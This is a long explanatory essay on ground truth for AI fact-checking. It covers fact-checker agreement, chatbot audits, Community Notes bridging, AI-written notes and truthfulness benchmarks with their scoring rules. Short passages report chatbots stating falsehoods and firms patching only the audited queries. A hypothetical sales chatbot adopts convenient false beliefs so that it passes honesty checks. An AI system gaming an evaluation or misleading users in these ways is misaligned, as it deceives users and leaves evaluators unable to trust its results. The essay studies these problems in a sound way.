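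Both arguments are hard to fault. Agreement is good evidence that fact-checkers aren't picking ratings at random, but it can't rule out a mistake they all make. It is more convincing when they have different politics and work separately. They don't always work separately, because whoever checks a claim second can read the first verdict. In AVeriTeC's development set, about 6% of the answers came from a fact-checking site, mostly because another organisation had already covered the same claim.

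AVeriTeC addresses some of the other objections. Its annotators separate the claims in each article, and the team discards opinions and unverifiable predictions, so Pelosi's sentence might not have been included. But the dataset still depends on what the journalists chose to check.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Amazeen's defence depends on how much fact-checkers agree, and two well-known studies seem to give opposite answers.

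Chloe Lim, in *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both, which left fewer than 80 to compare. The kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.52 for these statements, well below what social scientists normally accept when two people code the same material. The two outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale.

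In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), Sian Lee and colleagues collected 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes and found 749 claims that both had checked. After they adjusted for minor differences between the rating systems, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

The difference is probably due mainly to the material. Lim studied politicians' statements, which often contain some truth because politicians and their staff choose words they can defend. Snopes made its name checking rumours and hoaxes, which are more often simply false. The researchers also measured agreement differently. If one outlet rates a claim "false" and the other rates it "mostly false", that counts against agreement on Lim's scale, but Lee and colleagues could treat it as a minor difference.

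Unlike a plain count of conflicts, kappa also subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two fact-checkers each labelled a random 90% of claims false, they would still agree 82% of the time. But they would conflict on about 135 of 749 claims, so a single conflict is far fewer than chance would produce.

The two results are compatible. A developer's choice among these outlets matters little if the ground truth consists of viral rumours, but a lot if it consists of politicians' statements rated on a fine scale. Reducing the scale to two labels removes disagreements between "false" and "pants on fire", but it can turn a small disagreement between "half true" and "barely true" into a direct contradiction. Lim found the most disagreement in that part of the scale.

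Expert ratings of whole news sites also agree well. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found that most correlated strongly. They combined the sets into one covering 11,520 websites.

A correlation between raters' scores shows that they rank websites in a similar order, but not that they use the same cutoff for failing a site. Two raters could rank every site identically, yet one could fail the bottom 10% and the other the bottom 40%. A moderation model that demotes every failed site would then treat 30% of sites differently depending on which rater's cutoff the platform had adopted.

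### Audits that use a fact-checker's answers

Fact-checkers' verdicts now also serve as answer keys for testing commercial chatbots. In July 2026 NPR ran such a test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, along with its own fact-checks. For each story, the team wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

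NPR counted an answer as a successful debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots managed this about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

Some of the failures depended more on the scoring than on the facts, so people can dispute them without doubting NewsGuard's fact-checks. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, the chatbot added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before the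 caveat. Google objected to the method more generally and argued that many "failed" answers gave people useful context and links.

A bigger limitation is that every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have got full marks. Adding some true but surprising stories from the same countries would show whether chatbots can tell true stories from false ones.

Over five months, staff at Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about claims they were checking, both before and after publishing their articles. They recorded 39 major errors, though this count doesn't show how often the chatbots were wrong. Most of the examples concern the origin of a picture or video. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Google's Gemini said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Gemini also said that footage of a real market fire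 was AI-generated. Fact-checkers' verdicts are a good standard for such questions, because whether a picture came from the spacecraft has a definite answer.

Full Fact lists at least 20 chatbot mistakes from before it published its articles and six from afterwards, as one would expect if chatbots were finding and using the new articles. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers to such questions.

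This is encouraging if the fact-checks are right. But it means an audit based on a fact-checker's verdicts partly measures whether the chatbot draws on that fact-checker's work. If a verdict is wrong, the audit gives a chatbot full marks for repeating it and deducts marks for finding better evidence.

Companies can also change how a system responds to the tested questions without improving it more generally. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had updated some of its responses.

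### When the auditor also sells ratings

NewsGuard licenses its ratings and its data on false claims to technology companies, including AI developers. Bad audit results can therefore help it find customers, but it also has a reason not to embarrass the developers it hopes to sell to. NewsGuard kept the chatbots in its audits anonymous for a year "to encourage collaboration with the platforms". It began naming them in 2025, when it found that they answered every prompt and got 35% wrong. A developer that buys the data may also do better in the next audit, because the data is close to an answer key.

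The NPR test was only partly independent of NewsGuard, which chose the stories and wrote the fact-checks, though NPR's journalists judged the answers themselves. None of this shows that the results were skewed, and the stories were specific enough for others to check. But critics who distrust NewsGuard's ratings, including conservative outlets it rated unreliable, are unlikely to accept its fact-checks, however accurate they are.

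Full Fact doesn't have the same commercial interest, but it isn't neutral either, because it employs fact-checkers and argues that chatbots cannot replace them.

It would help if the people who judge a chatbot's answers were not the people who wrote the fact-check. For the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, academics tested chatbots on a claim that Labour's plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy. They compared the answers with an existing Full Fact article, which had found that the figure was out of date and did not come from an assessment of Labour's plans. An auditor could go further by drawing claims at random from several fact-checkers with different politics, and by keeping some questions secret so that companies can't fix the answers one at a time.

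### When deference works

Deferring to experts and fact-checkers works best for a claim about a single event or record, such as who shelled a building or where someone filmed a video. It also works better when several fact-checkers have separately reached the same verdict and published evidence that their critics can inspect. The model needs access to the fact-checkers' reasons as well as their ratings.

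Relying on experts works badly when the verdict depends on something the evidence can't settle. Facebook banned the claim that the coronavirus was man-made after consulting the World Health Organization, even though the question was still open. A model that treats the official starting age for mammograms as fact also adopts the judgement about acceptable risk behind it.

Both kinds of question can appear in the same test. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on topics that included voter ID and asylum support. Their five scoring criteria included whether claims were verifiably accurate and "civic responsibility", which covers whether information on democratically important questions is balanced. A chatbot's answer on whether voters need photo ID can be checked against the law, although the rules differ across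 the UK. Supporters and opponents of the requirement may well disagree about whether the chatbot gave a balanced account of the case for it, which is much more a matter of opinion. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, so readers can at least see what standard it applied.

A developer could separate facts from judgements by recording whether each verdict rests on a fact, an interpretation of what the speaker meant, or a view about balance or risk. It should also keep claims that competent fact-checkers disagree about, which AVeriTeC's procedure tends to discard. Those claims would make a useful separate test that penalises a model for sounding certain.

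## Resting verdicts on agreement across political divides

A correct verdict is unlikely to persuade readers who don't trust whoever gave it. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, a view much more common among Republicans than Democrats. Bridging is meant to avoid this problem by counting a judgement only when people who usually disagree with each other endorse it.

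The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where contributors' ratings decide which user-written notes everyone sees.

### The case for bridging

Bridging doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which experts to trust. Critics also can't easily dismiss a displayed note as the work of their opponents, because some people on their own side approved it. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results.

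Until February 2022, Twitter (now X) decided which notes to show by a simple vote. A note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, so any group that turned up in large enough numbers could get its own notes through.

A note also doesn't have to call a post true or false. A note under the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the Miami doctor could have said that investigators had not established a cause of death. People who disagree about whether the headline was misinformation might all find that useful. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who helped design the system, says his team wanted notes on polarising topics such as COVID-19 to help people who normally disagree.

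### How the model works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced the vote. Birdwatch was the original name of Community Notes. The model predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is in general. The two factors place raters and notes on a single line, with zero in the middle. The predicted rating goes up if a rater and a note are on the same side of zero and down if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint, and it determines whether the note appears.

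X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The software estimates all the values together from the ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar factors. In the US the resulting line closely follows party politics. In *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

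A small example shows why having many supporters isn't enough to get a note displayed. Suppose the overall mean is 0.5 and every rater intercept is 0. Raters on side A have a factor of +1 and those on side B have −1. Eight people from A and two from B rate a note.

| Who says "helpful" | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight from A, neither from B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
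| All eight from A, one of two from B | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All ten | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row, the model has to predict 1 for side A and 0 for side B. A note factor of 0.5 does this with the intercept at zero, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. When all ten raters approve, the intercept has to rise to 0.5 instead, because the factor would push the predictions for the two sides in opposite directions. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for display at 0.40, so the note in the middle row would not be shown despite 90% approval. If everyone on side A approved, at least 80% of side B would also have to approve for the note to be shown, however few raters side B had.

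The real model also uses regularisation, a penalty that keeps each value near zero unless the ratings justify a larger one. This matters when only one side has rated a note. If eight people from A approve and nobody from B has voted, either an intercept of 0.5 or a factor of 0.5 would explain the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues penalise intercepts five times as heavily as factors. With their penalties, and the other values fixed as above, the factor is about 0.42 and the intercept about 0.08, so the note stays hidden.

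In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of −0.08 or lower was rated "not helpful", and anything between −0.08 and 0.40 needed more ratings. X has since added other conditions, so the 0.40 threshold is no longer the only criterion. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists several, including a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, a minimum balance of helpful ratings, and extra models for particular topics and groups. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

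The system also filters its raters. In 2022 it ignored anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time. Together with a filter on people who wrote poor notes, this removed roughly half of the raters. Requiring this agreement keeps out careless people and vandals, but it can also exclude people who sincerely and consistently reject what the others agree on.

### Accuracy and effects on readers

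The notes that X displays seem to be mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the topic researchers have checked most carefully. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and others, who judged 97% of the vaccine notes they examined entirely accurate. Note writers can check vaccine claims against a large scientific literature, so the figure may not hold for notes about a politician's record.

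For *The trust-consensus paradox* (2025), de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed the 50 notes rated helpful most often and found that 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. Elsewhere in the data, they found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated propaganda sites in notes that raters had found helpful. Some of those notes may have cited the sites only to show where a false claim came from.

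Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change what readers believe. They showed Twitter users a misleading tweet, with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by the new type of model reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. But the team used that survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

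It is less clear that bridging selects better notes than voting did. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The same researchers found that after February 2022, contributors' ratings divided them less cleanly into two opposing camps, even though the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. This suggests that people still criticised each other's notes, but less along party lines. Contributors knew about the new rule from a banner in the app, so they may have adapted to it. Other things on Twitter also changed in those months, and the study had no comparison group.

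Notes also reduce sharing. When Twitter randomly chose which users would see notes, those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Later studies that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fell 46% after a note appeared and, by another method, that notes reduced a post's spread by 62%. One of these studies also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

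### Few notes appear, and most appear late

Those effects depend on a note appearing, and most notes never appear. Of the notes that called a post misleading, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X had displayed 12.0% and raters had rejected 2.8%. Raters had never agreed enough on the other 85.2% for them to be displayed or rejected. In June 2026 Andreou and Sirivianos reported that X had displayed 10.9% of the notes they analysed.

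Estimates of the delay vary more. de la Fuente and colleagues report a median of 15.6 hours between a post and its displayed note, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report 15 hours and 17 minutes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 65.7 hours. These figures are compatible because a minority of notes that arrive days late will raise the average without moving the median much.

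Even 15 hours is slow for X. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving at that rate, about 83% have already happened when the typical note appears. A note that then cuts reposts by 46% would prevent only about 8% of the post's total. Notes that appear within an hour or two prevent far more reposts.

Much of the delay comes before anyone has written a note. In early 2025, half of the notes that succeeded did so within 4 hours and 47 minutes of their submission. Writing notes sooner could therefore help a lot, even if raters took just as long to agree.

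*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared because new ratings cost them their helpful status. Once a note was visible, people who usually agreed with its author became more supportive and people who usually disagreed became more hostile. Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were especially likely to disappear.

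Some notes appear too early and deserve to lose their status, but some posters organise the hostile ratings. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers, who had claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event", asked followers to vote down the note on the post. The note received a surge of unhelpful ratings within an hour and then disappeared. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with over 160,000 subscribers that did the same to a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, which lost its status after about a day. X locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, which limits later campaigns but not those in the first few days.

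### The most polarised topics

Bridging works best on topics that don't divide people politically. The figures below come from two teams that searched for different keywords, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Topic | Notes displayed in the US, to March 2025 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Notes displayed worldwide, to June 2026 (Andreou and Sirivianos) |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 39.0% | 27.2% |
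| Russia and Ukraine | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | not given | 9.0% |
| Candidates, parties or elections | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Immigration | not given | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 5.5% | 6.3% |

These rates could mean that good political notes are failing, or that people write more bad notes about politics, which ought to fail. To separate the two explanations, someone has to judge the notes that X never displayed.

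De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that had the most ratings and judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published only two. The posts left without notes included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The sample is tiny, and a critic could dispute the analysts' judgement, but the study shows that raters failed to agree about a claim on which the evidence is clear.

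Some posts lack a visible note because nobody has written one, rather than because raters disagree. The same team collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which together had more than 111 million views. Only 10% of the posts had a visible note, and the median delay was 46 hours. About half of the posts without one had at least one proposed note that had not drawn enough helpful ratings, and the rest had no proposed notes.

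Wojcik and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2022, warning that in an extreme case the system could become good at judging notes only on trivial topics. At the time, they were still seeing high-quality notes on contentious ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that people's trust in Community Notes may depend partly on it not displaying notes on the most divisive claims. If so, displaying more notes on those claims could reduce that trust. Nobody has tested this directly.

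### When politics has more than one axis

The model places everyone on one line, but people can disagree in more than one way. One conservative may trust public health agencies while another doesn't. If both approve a note about vaccines, they agree despite that difference, but the model treats them as two people from the same side.

Suppose a country's voters divide over both economics and trust in institutions, and a note corrects a vaccine claim by citing the health ministry. Voters on both the left and right find the note helpful if they trust institutions and unhelpful if they don't. On a left–right line, each side is evenly split, so the note's intercept and factor are both zero. It looks like a note that nobody feels strongly about, although half the country likes it and half rejects it.

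Now suppose that distrustful voters rarely rate notes. Left and right seem to agree, so the intercept rises and the note appears. But the note hasn't won agreement between the people who are actually divided about vaccines. So a single axis can hide a note's support or make agreement look broader than it is.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested how many axes, or factors, are needed to predict real ratings. They fitted versions of the model to 212.9 million ratings and, on a slightly later dataset, checked how well each version predicted ratings it had not been fitted to. The typical error fell from 0.377 with no factors to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, but a third barely helped. In 2022 Wojcik and colleagues had found little benefit from a second factor, but they had only about 124,000 ratings.

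The researchers interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. To check that the axis reflected more than those two topics, they estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings on these two. The second axis improved the predictions more than the first did. This is good evidence that a second kind of disagreement exists, although it doesn't show that institutional trust is the right name for it.

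X was less likely to display notes that divided raters along the second axis. Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, it displayed 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the second axis to the model wouldn't by itself get the other notes displayed, because their intercepts were low in both versions. X would have to decide whether notes must bridge both divides, which would reduce the number displayed, or just one of them, which would increase it.

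Outside the US, the meaning of the single axis varies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared it with people's political positions in 13 countries, estimating those positions from the members of parliament each person followed. The axis matched each country's main political divide fairly well, with the closest match in Poland and the weakest in Israel. In some countries, including Japan and Brazil, that divide reflected attitudes towards elites as well as left-right differences.

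This is better than imposing American politics on everyone. But in a country with several parties, two parties that disagree on a secondary issue may fall on the same side of the main divide. Agreement between their supporters would then count for little, even on a post about that issue. The system is also built to withhold notes that split people along the main divide, so it is weakest during national elections, when that divide matters most.

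A more basic problem for small language communities is a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million. X had displayed 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. Greek notes typically had about half as many ratings, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the displayed share rose to 11.7%. Among the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after the adjustment. Recruiting more raters would probably help Greek users more than changing the formula would.

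### AI-written notes

A shortage of note writers is easier to fix. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, with only people rating them. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. Their notes are labelled and appear publicly under the same rules as human-written notes.

The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes displayed per day grew by 86%.

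The Community Writer looks for posts on which users have asked for a note or shown other signs of doubt, such as asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. One model predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that seem weak, unnecessary or badly sourced. After a note is submitted, another model tracks its ratings and can delete a failing note after as few as three.

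Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no proposed note written by a person and 30% had none written by AI. They take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some of those posts might have received a human note later if the AI had not written one first, so the figure doesn't show how many would have gone without a note if there were no AI notes.

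In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, an independent team, Li and Bakker (2026), built an AI writer that posted 1,614 notes over three months. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from ordinary contributors. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters credited the AI notes more often than the human ones with neutral language and good sources.

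X still displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%). The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes often arrived later and drew fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

These results show that AI can write notes people like. But the Community Writer's models learn from what raters approved in the past, so the model that chooses posts learns to skip those on which raters rarely agree, including posts that are plainly false. X reinforces this by letting more successful AI writers submit more notes. A writer with a 10% success rate, after subtracting its rejected notes, may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may submit 500. A writer that concentrates on scams can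 therefore write far more notes than one that takes on election fraud claims. This saves raters' time, but it could widen the gap in coverage between easy and divisive topics.

### Other platforms

Meta launched its own version in the US in April 2025, after announcing that it would end its fact-checking partnerships there. It covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads and builds on X's published algorithm. Like X's system, it looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, and it relies only on their rating history, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*. TikTok introduced a similar feature called Footnotes but kept its professional fact-checkers.

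X's data provide some support for TikTok's approach. Only 3.5% of proposed notes cite a professional fact-check, but in the US 21% of notes that cite one reach helpful status, compared with 15% of all notes. The rate is highest, at 27%, when the note's author leans right. Careful writers may be more likely to cite fact-checks, so the citation itself may not explain the difference. Still, a platform that stops paying fact-checkers may reduce the supply of evidence its volunteers use to persuade each other.

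### Turning notes into a benchmark

Developers can also use displayed notes as ground truth. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting misinformation, bases its answer key on notes that raters found helpful in 2025. The team kept notes on politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, and removed those about images or video. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then turned 11,545 posts and their notes into 15,992 separate claims. A claim from a post is labelled false if the note refutes it, and a claim that the note supports is labelled true.

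This has two advantages over LIAR and AVeriTeC, which depend on professional fact-checkers. The claims come from a wider range of posts, and the team can rerun the process on new notes, which makes it harder for a model to score well by reproducing memorised answers.

The test claims were hard for models that couldn't look anything up. On a scale that counts true and false claims equally, with 100 as a perfect score, Grok 4.3 scored 53.9 without web search or extended reasoning and 83.8 with search. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 68.0 to 78.1. Finding evidence clearly helped, though newer models would probably do better.

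The labels are imperfect. When members of the team judged a sample of claims, they agreed with the note-based label 90.3% of the time. Some mismatches arose when GPT-5.5 changed the claim slightly, for example by turning "the highest" into "among the highest". In others, the note dealt with the background to a claim without settling the claim. A third group depended on disputed legal or historical descriptions, such as the status of Kashmir. A model could lose marks on these claims for giving a reasonable answer, so small differences between high scores may mean little.

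The benchmark contains only claims from posts where Community Notes raters reached agreement so, like Community Notes, it leaves out many of the falsehoods that divide people most. A model could score well on it and still handle claims about stolen elections badly.

### Agreement is not truth

The main objection to bridging is that people who disagree about politics can still share a misconception and approve a false note. An accurate note also stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it, however strong the evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti criticise the system for "relying on consensus rather than factuality".

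Defenders can reply that agreement between opponents is evidence of truth, because their biases push in opposite directions. Suppose half of the notes proposed on side A's posts are accurate. Side B is happy to see A corrected, so it approves 90% of the accurate notes and 60% of the inaccurate ones. Side A is reluctant, so it approves only 40% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones.

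| Which notes the platform displays | Share of displayed notes that are accurate | Share of accurate notes that it displays |
|---|---|---|
| Those that B approves | 60% | 90% |
| Those that both sides approve | 92% | 36% |

These figures assume that, among equally accurate notes, one side's approval doesn't make the other's more likely. Under that assumption, bridging makes the displayed notes much more reliable but hides almost two-thirds of accurate notes. The real data roughly fit this pattern, as displayed notes seem mostly accurate and many good political notes never appear.

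The assumption fails when both sides share a source of error. In March 2020 the World Health Organization said COVID-19 was not airborne, which turned out to be wrong. A note repeating that statement might have won broad approval at the time. Professional fact-checkers could have made the same mistake, since they would have relied on the same experts. Bridging protects against partisan error much better than against errors that nearly everyone makes.

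The reply is also stronger for displaying notes than for training models. X can leave a post without a note and not declare it accurate, but a chatbot usually has to answer the question a user asks. If its developer rewards only answers that both sides like, the chatbot may learn to leave out true statements that one side dislikes. The weight of evidence should decide how it answers whether vaccines cause autism, even if the two sides stop agreeing.

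A developer can reasonably treat a displayed note as good evidence that a post is misleading. But if the developer labelled every post without a note "accurate", a moderation model trained on those labels would learn to approve the falsehoods that divide people most.

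## Penalising only clear and avoidable falsehoods

Neither fact-checkers nor agreement between opponents can settle every question that users ask AI systems. A developer could leave open questions alone and penalise only falsehoods that are clear and that the system could have avoided. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) works out such a proposal in detail. Its standards would apply to statements by AI systems and would not restrict what people say.

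### Truth instead of honesty

Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means stating only what is true, from honesty, which means stating only what one believes. A rule requiring honesty would be hard to enforce, though it may sound fairer because people usually forgive sincere mistakes. It is often unclear what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything, and a developer could evade the rule by building a system that nobody can interpret. Responsibility could also be hard to assign within a complicated system, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false.

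Penalising AI systems only for dishonesty could also encourage convenient beliefs. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot by rewarding it for selling hats and penalising it only for contradicting its own beliefs. The chatbot could come to believe that the hats block all ultraviolet light. It would then pass every honesty check and still mislead customers, but an evaluator who tested the hats would catch the falsehood.

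Ideally, an AI system would also be clear, know the limits of its knowledge and never mislead anyone with true statements. Evans and colleagues want all this but think it is too vague to enforce as a first standard. They start with the narrower goal of not stating falsehoods, which a system can always meet by staying silent.

### What makes a falsehood negligent

A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, and an AI system could feasibly have known this. Evaluators judge the likelihood using everything they know, including evidence that came out later. They judge feasibility by what information the system could easily have obtained and how well AI systems at the time understood the subject. The system's reasons for making the statement don't matter.

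For example, the World Health Organization claimed in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. A chatbot that repeated this claim at the time would have stated a falsehood, but probably not a negligent one, whereas repeating it years later would have been negligent.

To test whether a falsehood was avoidable, evaluators could put the same question to other AI systems built for similar purposes. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a sales chatbot claims that the hats it sells block almost all ultraviolet light, but they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems give a more accurate answer or reply "I don't know". Evaluators should not judge a chatbot by its own abilities, because companies could then escape penalties by using weak systems.

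This comparison fails if every hat seller's chatbot has the same incentive to exaggerate. Evaluators would then need to build their own AI systems for comparison, which could be expensive. With either method, the standard would rise as AI improved.

Penalties should also rise sharply with severity. One option is to give each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and measure how false it is with this formula:

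degree of falsehood = (1 − accuracy)^a

A larger value of a puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. If a is 1, two claims with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. If a is 3, it takes eight such claims. A larger value would therefore make disputes over intermediate ratings matter less, which is useful because Chloe Lim found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* disagreed most about statements in the middle of the scale.

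### The minimum wage

On some questions, people confidently disagree without anyone making an obvious error. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. They suggest that evaluators who can't settle a question should penalise only overconfident answers. In the table below, the two statements that play down job losses are based on theirs, and the rest apply the same rule.

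| What the AI system says | Should evaluators penalise it? |
|---|---|
| A high minimum wage does not reduce employment. | Yes. It is overconfident. |
| A high minimum wage reduces employment. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, but many people read the evidence differently. | No |
| Minimum wages seem to reduce employment, but many people read the evidence differently. | No |
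| All economists agree about the effect. | Yes. Anyone can check this, and it is false. |

Evaluators can apply this rule without deciding who is right about the minimum wage. They do have to decide that the question is open.

The rule would also have treated both sides of the debate about the origin of COVID-19 alike. In February 2021, a chatbot could have said that the virus might be man-made, but not that it was certainly man-made or had certainly passed naturally from an animal. Facebook's rule for human posts, by contrast, banned the claim that the virus was man-made but allowed confident claims of a natural origin.

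Adding a probability doesn't necessarily make a claim modest. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that says that it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. This claim is still overconfident, because it suggests that nobody needs to investigate further. Probabilities are easier to judge when there is a record to compare them with. If a system estimates the chance of rain on a date next year, evaluators can check its estimate against past weather.

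### Benchmarks that avoid open questions

Several truthfulness benchmarks similarly limit what they penalise, mainly through which questions they include and how they score a model that declines to answer.

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its standard is literal truth about the real world, so a claim that is true only according to astrology or folklore counts as false. An answer passes if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by giving that answer every time, so the researchers also scored how informative the answers were. Others have since used TruthfulQA to train models as well as test them.

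SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers released in 2024, has more than 4,000 short questions, each with one indisputable answer that should not change over time. Question writers could ask which city a couple met in, for instance, but not simply where they met, because the name of an office might also be correct. Requiring one indisputable answer excludes questions about the effect of the minimum wage and most other things people argue about. A high score therefore shows that a model knows undisputed facts, but not that it handles disputed claims well.

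*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers more specialised knowledge. An AI system wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020.

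Models answer these questions without searching the web. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. A separate model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

### When guessing pays

The benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for a partial answer or none. Its main score is the average, converted to a scale from −100 to 100. The SimpleQA paper had suggested the general form of this rule, with a penalty that testers can adjust.

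Call the penalty k, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score from answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

Declining to answer scores 0, so answering raises the model's expected score only if p, its probability of being correct, is greater than k/(1 + k). Without a penalty for wrong answers (k = 0), even a wild guess is worth making. If k is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and if k is 3, only when it is more than 75% confident.

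Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 90% sure of its answer to 50 of them, 60% sure on 30 and 10% sure on 20, and these confidence levels are exactly right.

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 30 | −40 |
| When at least 60% sure | 63 | 17 | 20 | 63 | 46 | 12 |
| When at least 90% sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |

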